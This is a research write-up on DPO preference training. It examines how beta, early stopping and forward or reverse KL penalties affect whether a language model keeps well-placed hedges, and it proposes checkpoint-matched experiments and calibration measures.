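Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained Qwen3-4B at different values of beta, with the same learning rate and a basic optimiser that does not rescale its updates. The initial gradient was proportional to beta, to within about 2%. The model ended 0.54 nats per token away from the reference model at a beta of 0.01, and 0.83 away at 0.002. At a still smaller beta, the model barely moved even though the KL constraint was at its weakest.

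Kruzhilov explains this by assuming that training effectively stops once the gradient drops below some threshold $\tau$. The log-ratio difference between the chosen and rejected answers then ends at

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

With $\tau$ at 0.0006, close to Kruzhilov's estimate, a run at a beta of 0.001 never starts learning. The formula gives a difference of about 424 at a beta of 0.002, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. It predicts the shape of the curve better than the exact distances. Optimisers such as AdamW hide much of the effect, except at very small betas.

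Comparing runs at equal loss does not remove the ambiguity, because a smaller beta requires a larger difference between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios to reach the same loss. Kruzhilov trained one model with a beta of 0.01 and another with a beta of 0.02, choosing learning rates to compensate. The models' validation losses were almost identical, but their KL divergences from the reference model differed about threefold, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points.

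Training length can also confound comparisons between betas. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) reports accuracies of 79.5%, 85.5% and 92.0% at betas of 0.5, 1 and 3 for a system trained to look up medical insurance rules. The paper attributes the improvement to the stronger KL constraint, but those runs lasted 500, 1,000 and 2,000 epochs, so longer training could explain it just as well.

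Researchers disagree about what a larger beta does. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) and *SP^2DPO* (2026) both treat it as stronger pressure to follow the preferences, whereas in the original derivation it holds the model closer to the reference. Beta has both effects. *The Viscosity of Logic* also found that two runs ending at the same beta by different routes produced measurably different models. A fair comparison therefore starts every run from the reference model and keeps beta constant within each run.

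### Comparing models that have moved equally far

A better test compares checkpoints instead of final models. It can reuse the starting model and the preference pairs from the fixed-beta experiment, with hedged versions winning either 50% or 30% of the hedge pairs. Researchers would save about 20 checkpoints from each run and measure hedging, preference accuracy and KL at each. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward.

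Comparing checkpoints at equal preference accuracy shows whether a method preserves hedging without fitting the preference data less well. A second comparison, at equal KL divergence from the reference model, shows whether the method preserves more hedging than other methods that stay equally close to that model.

Preference accuracy can stay high when a model's written answers deteriorate, so the test also needs to examine the answers. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, lowered beta from 0.1 to 0.005, and the accuracy of Mistral 7B stayed between 72% and 77%. At 0.005, Tulu 2 7B still ranked 75% of pairs correctly, even though its written answers had become degenerate.

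Researchers should match models on reverse KL, estimated on the trained model's own samples. Forward KL rises when hedges go missing, so matching on it would partly match the models on hedging, the outcome being tested. KL per answer grows with length, and Liu, Liu and Cohan found that smaller betas generally produced longer answers. Researchers should therefore check whether the conclusions also hold for KL per token.

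Stopping ordinary DPO early and lowering its learning rate are two controls that keep the model near the reference without changing the objective. If a higher beta preserves no more hedges than early stopping at the same KL, it helps only by keeping the model closer to the reference. If the lower learning rate preserves more hedges than early stopping at the same KL, large steps contribute to the loss of hedging.

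### Four interventions

The baseline is DPO at a beta of 0.1. Each intervention makes one change:

- **Higher beta.** Beta rises to 0.5, and the loss gains no new term.
- **Reverse KL on the model's own samples.** The model writes new answers during training, and the loss adds a reverse KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, estimated from them.
- **Forward KL on the reference model's samples.** The reference model writes answers before training, and the loss adds a forward KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, estimated from them. Since the reference model is fixed, this amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's own answers.
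- **Forward KL only where the reference model hedges.** The penalty is the same, but it covers only prompts on which the reference model hedges in, say, at least 20% of its answers.

The last intervention must select only by prompt and keep all of the reference model's answers to the selected prompts. Suppose the reference model hedges in 40% of its answers to a question. Fine-tuning on all of those answers pulls the trained model towards hedging 40% of the time, but fine-tuning on only the hedged ones pulls it towards 100%. Hedging would then seem well preserved, although the penalty had made the model hedge more than the reference model does.

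The penalties should use prompts from outside both the preference pairs and the test questions. Several values of $\lambda$ would give each method checkpoints over the same range of KL. The table shows what each explanation predicts, compared with ordinary DPO stopped at the same KL:

| Explanation | Higher beta | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Forward KL where the reference hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
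| Biased preference data | No gain | No gain | Saves hedges, but fits the hedge pairs less well | Same, mainly on similar prompts |
| Squeezing or similar answer pairs | Little gain | Saves mostly common hedges | Saves common and unlikely hedges at little cost | Same, mainly on similar prompts |
| Unlikely tokens fade | Little gain | Saves hedges only where they are likely | Saves hedges and equally unlikely plain words | Same, mainly on similar prompts |
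| Too much movement, in any direction | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |

The first row follows from the formula for the ideal policy. Changing beta in that formula moves the policy along a single curve, and each point on the curve has a different KL. Two ideal policies with the same KL are therefore the same policy, however they were reached. Using forward KL produces a policy that is not on this curve, because forward KL penalises the policy more for dropping something the reference model used to write.

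The first two rows differ in whether the labels are neutral about hedging. When hedged versions win 50% of the hedge pairs, the rewards don't penalise hedging, so forward KL can restore hedges without making the model worse at predicting preferences. When hedged versions win only 30%, every hedge it restores conflicts with the labels. The last row is the simplest form of the weak-KL explanation, and it would be wrong if forward KL preserved more hedges than early stopping did.

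### How an average hides a lost tail

Hedging can disappear from the questions that need it with almost no effect on the average KL. Suppose the reference model hedges in 60% of its answers to 50 difficult questions and never hedges on another 950, and training removes every hedge. If we count only whether an answer hedges, the reverse KL is 0.92 nats on each difficult question and zero on the rest, which averages 0.046. If each answer is 200 tokens long and its wording has drifted by 0.1 nats per token, the average total KL is 20 nats per answer, and the lost hedges account for about 0.2% of that.

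Average forward KL can stay low even when a model loses most of its hedging. If training cut the hedge rate on the difficult questions from 60% to 0.6%, forward KL would average only 0.12 nats over the whole set. Researchers would therefore need to report KL separately for prompts where the reference model hedges, along with the log-probability of hedges at fixed positions.

Liu, Liu and Cohan observed a similar imbalance among tokens. The average log-probability of most tokens changed little during DPO, but for a few it fell by as much as 10. Smaller betas produced more of these large changes. They concluded that a constraint on whole answers does not prevent extreme changes to single tokens. Among the ten frequent tokens that lost the most, the token that ends an answer had the largest drop, which is consistent with the longer output. They did not analyse hedges separately.

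### Results from varying the strength of the constraint

In 2024, Liu, Liu and Cohan found that weakening the KL constraint generally raised a model's scores up to a point, after which they fell. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B scored 14.0 at a beta of 0.1, 16.3 at 0.01 and 12.4 at 0.005. Tulu 2 7B peaked at 10.5 with a beta of 0.02. Many developers would choose beta by such a score, which doesn't reward warnings that users need, so they could easily choose a setting that removes hedges.

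Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured calibration at betas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 in *Beyond Reverse KL*, which introduced f-DPO. Calibration error rose during training, but less at higher betas. They measured how well the model's probabilities for two given answers predicted which one raters had chosen, a test that involves no hedging. They also didn't match the runs for distance from the reference model, so early stopping might have worked equally well.

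They also prove that if the KL divergence between two models is the same on every prompt, their calibration errors can differ by at most $2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This limit is useful only when the KL is very small, because it reaches 1, the largest possible error, at 0.125 nats. In Kruzhilov's runs, the KL for a single token was often several times that.

More recent evidence favours early stopping. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, trained Mistral 7B with DPO for ten epochs and tested it on 22,267 factual questions. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. They also tried a version of DPO with a cap, which stops training on a pair once the gap between its implicit rewards reaches

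$$M = 3.8\, e^{-H/\log |V|}$$

Here $H$ is the reference model's entropy on the prompt and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

| Training | Accuracy | Confident errors | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1 epoch | 47.6% | 1,630 | 0.282 |
| DPO, 10 epochs | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.410 |
| Capped DPO, 10 epochs | 47.6% | 1,480 | 0.363 |

Over ten epochs, the cap clearly helped. But one epoch of ordinary DPO gave the same accuracy and a lower calibration error than ten epochs with the cap, though it made 10% more confident errors. The cap is meant to tighten where the reference model is uncertain, but does so only slightly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an entropy of 2 nats lowers the cap from 3.8 to 3.1. Like IPO's target, the cap limits the gap between two answers and sets no minimum probability for a hedge. The study measured the probability of answers but did not examine their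 wording.

The clearest account of the trade-off in using a KL penalty comes from reinforcement learning. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points. Without a penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on the training routes but eventually produced only one route for each start and destination. A stronger penalty preserved more routes but lowered training accuracy.

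In Wang, Shen and colleagues' analysis, the KL penalty works as it does in the formula for the ideal policy, except that $\lambda$ replaces beta as its strength and the chance that a step belongs to a valid route replaces the reward. If the only valid step starts with a probability of 1%, it rises above 99% with $\lambda$ at 0.1, but reaches only 2.7% with $\lambda$ at 1. They conclude that KL control helps when the starting model is already capable and can hinder learning when it is weak. The equivalent condition for hedging is that the reference model already hedges in the right places.

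### Results from varying its direction

In DPO, forward KL has kept answers more varied than reverse KL, but with much lower accuracy. Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's preference data and measured 67.2% accuracy with reverse KL and 54.3% with forward KL, where guessing would give about 50%. The entropy of the answers was 12.25 with reverse KL and 13.01 with forward KL. The forward-KL model may have stayed varied largely because it learned so little about the preferences. Comparing the two at equal accuracy would show whether this is the reason.

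Token-level DPO seemed to avoid the trade-off. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same base model and dataset:

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.4% | 3.20 |
| f-DPO with forward KL | 54.7% | 4.71 |
| TDPO, first version | 60.1% | 4.73 |
| TDPO, second version | 67.3% | 4.92 |

The second version beat DPO on both measures, so its variety can't be due to weaker preference learning. But the size of its advantage is doubtful, because the DPO baseline was nearly eight points less accurate than the one Wang, Jiang and colleagues had trained. TDPO's 67.3% only matches that earlier baseline. *TGDPO* (2025) later found that TDPO performed very close to DPO on three general benchmarks. The entropy result is still encouraging, but higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean more hedges.

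In reinforcement learning, the direction of the penalty mattered most on unfamiliar tasks. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries. The table shows the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts on two query benchmarks, and its average over six mathematics tests with 8 to 64 attempts per problem:

| Training | Queries like those in training | Queries from another benchmark | Mathematics |
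|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

The two directions performed equally well on familiar queries, but in mathematics reverse KL did worse than no penalty. The methods differed in more than direction, however. The forward-KL method penalised drift only on prompts that the model had solved in at least six of eight attempts, and it used a correct answer from the starting model for each, which in effect trained the model on its own correct solutions.

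Li, Zhou and colleagues provide a useful precedent for a targeted penalty. They used a variant that blends the two directions and protected only the 692 of 8,958 prompts that the model had solved every time. The model then solved 87.2% of the problems on the second query benchmark, compared with 80.6% for GRPO. Protecting a small set of prompts can therefore preserve behaviour well beyond that set. But this selection would be wrong for hedging, because it covers the questions where a warning is least useful and discards every wrong answer, including those with justified hedges.

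### Keeping hedges where the model is often wrong

A method succeeds if the model keeps hedging on questions it often gets wrong and does not hedge more on those it usually gets right. The overall hedge rate does not measure this. For example, two models might each answer 100 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 30% accuracy. Both hedge on 50 answers, but model A hedges on 45 hard questions and 5 easy ones, while model B hedges on 25 of each. In this example, right and wrong answers within each set of questions are equally likely to be hedged.

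| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall hedge rate | 25% | 25% |
| Hedged answers that are wrong | 64% | 40% |
| Unhedged answers that are wrong | 32% | 40% |
| Calibration error | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.26 |

A reader can use model A's hedges to decide what to check, but model B's carry no information. The last two rows depend on the probability of being right that readers give each answer, based on how certain it sounds. This is assumed to be 40% for hedged answers and 70% for unhedged ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *SAGE* (2026), a method for training models to express uncertainty, similarly converts expressed uncertainty to confidence before calculating both measures.

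Adding caution everywhere is a poor substitute for useful hedging. When Huang, Li and colleagues instructed Llama 3 8B to express uncertainty, its confident errors fell by only 5.6%, and it kept just 65.2% of its correct answers. They attribute the lost correct answers to evasive hedging.

Before training, researchers should check that the reference model hedges more on hard questions than on easy ones. If it behaves like model B, perfect KL control will preserve useless hedges. The study also needs a run that is expected to succeed, to show that the measurements can detect an improvement. This run could adapt the method in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), which lowers the stated confidence of wrong claims in a model's answer, raises that of right ones, and uses DPO to train the model to prefer the corrected version. The same procedure with hedges in place of confidence ratings should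 move a model towards A's pattern. If the measurements missed that change, a null result for the KL penalties would be weak evidence that they don't work.

### When a judge counts success as failure

Several AI judges in the tests of preference data favoured answers without hedges, and such a judge would give a lower score to a model that kept them. Suppose two models write equally good answers, but one hedges in 30% of them and the other in 5%, independently of each other. When only one answer hedges, the judge picks the hedged answer 25% of the time, and otherwise it chooses at random. The model that kept its hedges wins only 44% of comparisons. A developer who relied on this score would reject the KL penalty, or keep lowering beta until the hedges had gone.

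Factual questions with known answers avoid part of the problem, because a program can check the answer and ignore the tone. For open-ended requests, researchers could remove the hedges from both models' answers before the judge compares them, and then assess hedging separately. If a biased judge also labelled the held-out pairs used to measure preference accuracy, a model that hedges well will appear to have learned less, and researchers who match models on accuracy will compare it with the wrong checkpoint. Using only pairs in which both answers hedge, or neither does, prevents most of that error.
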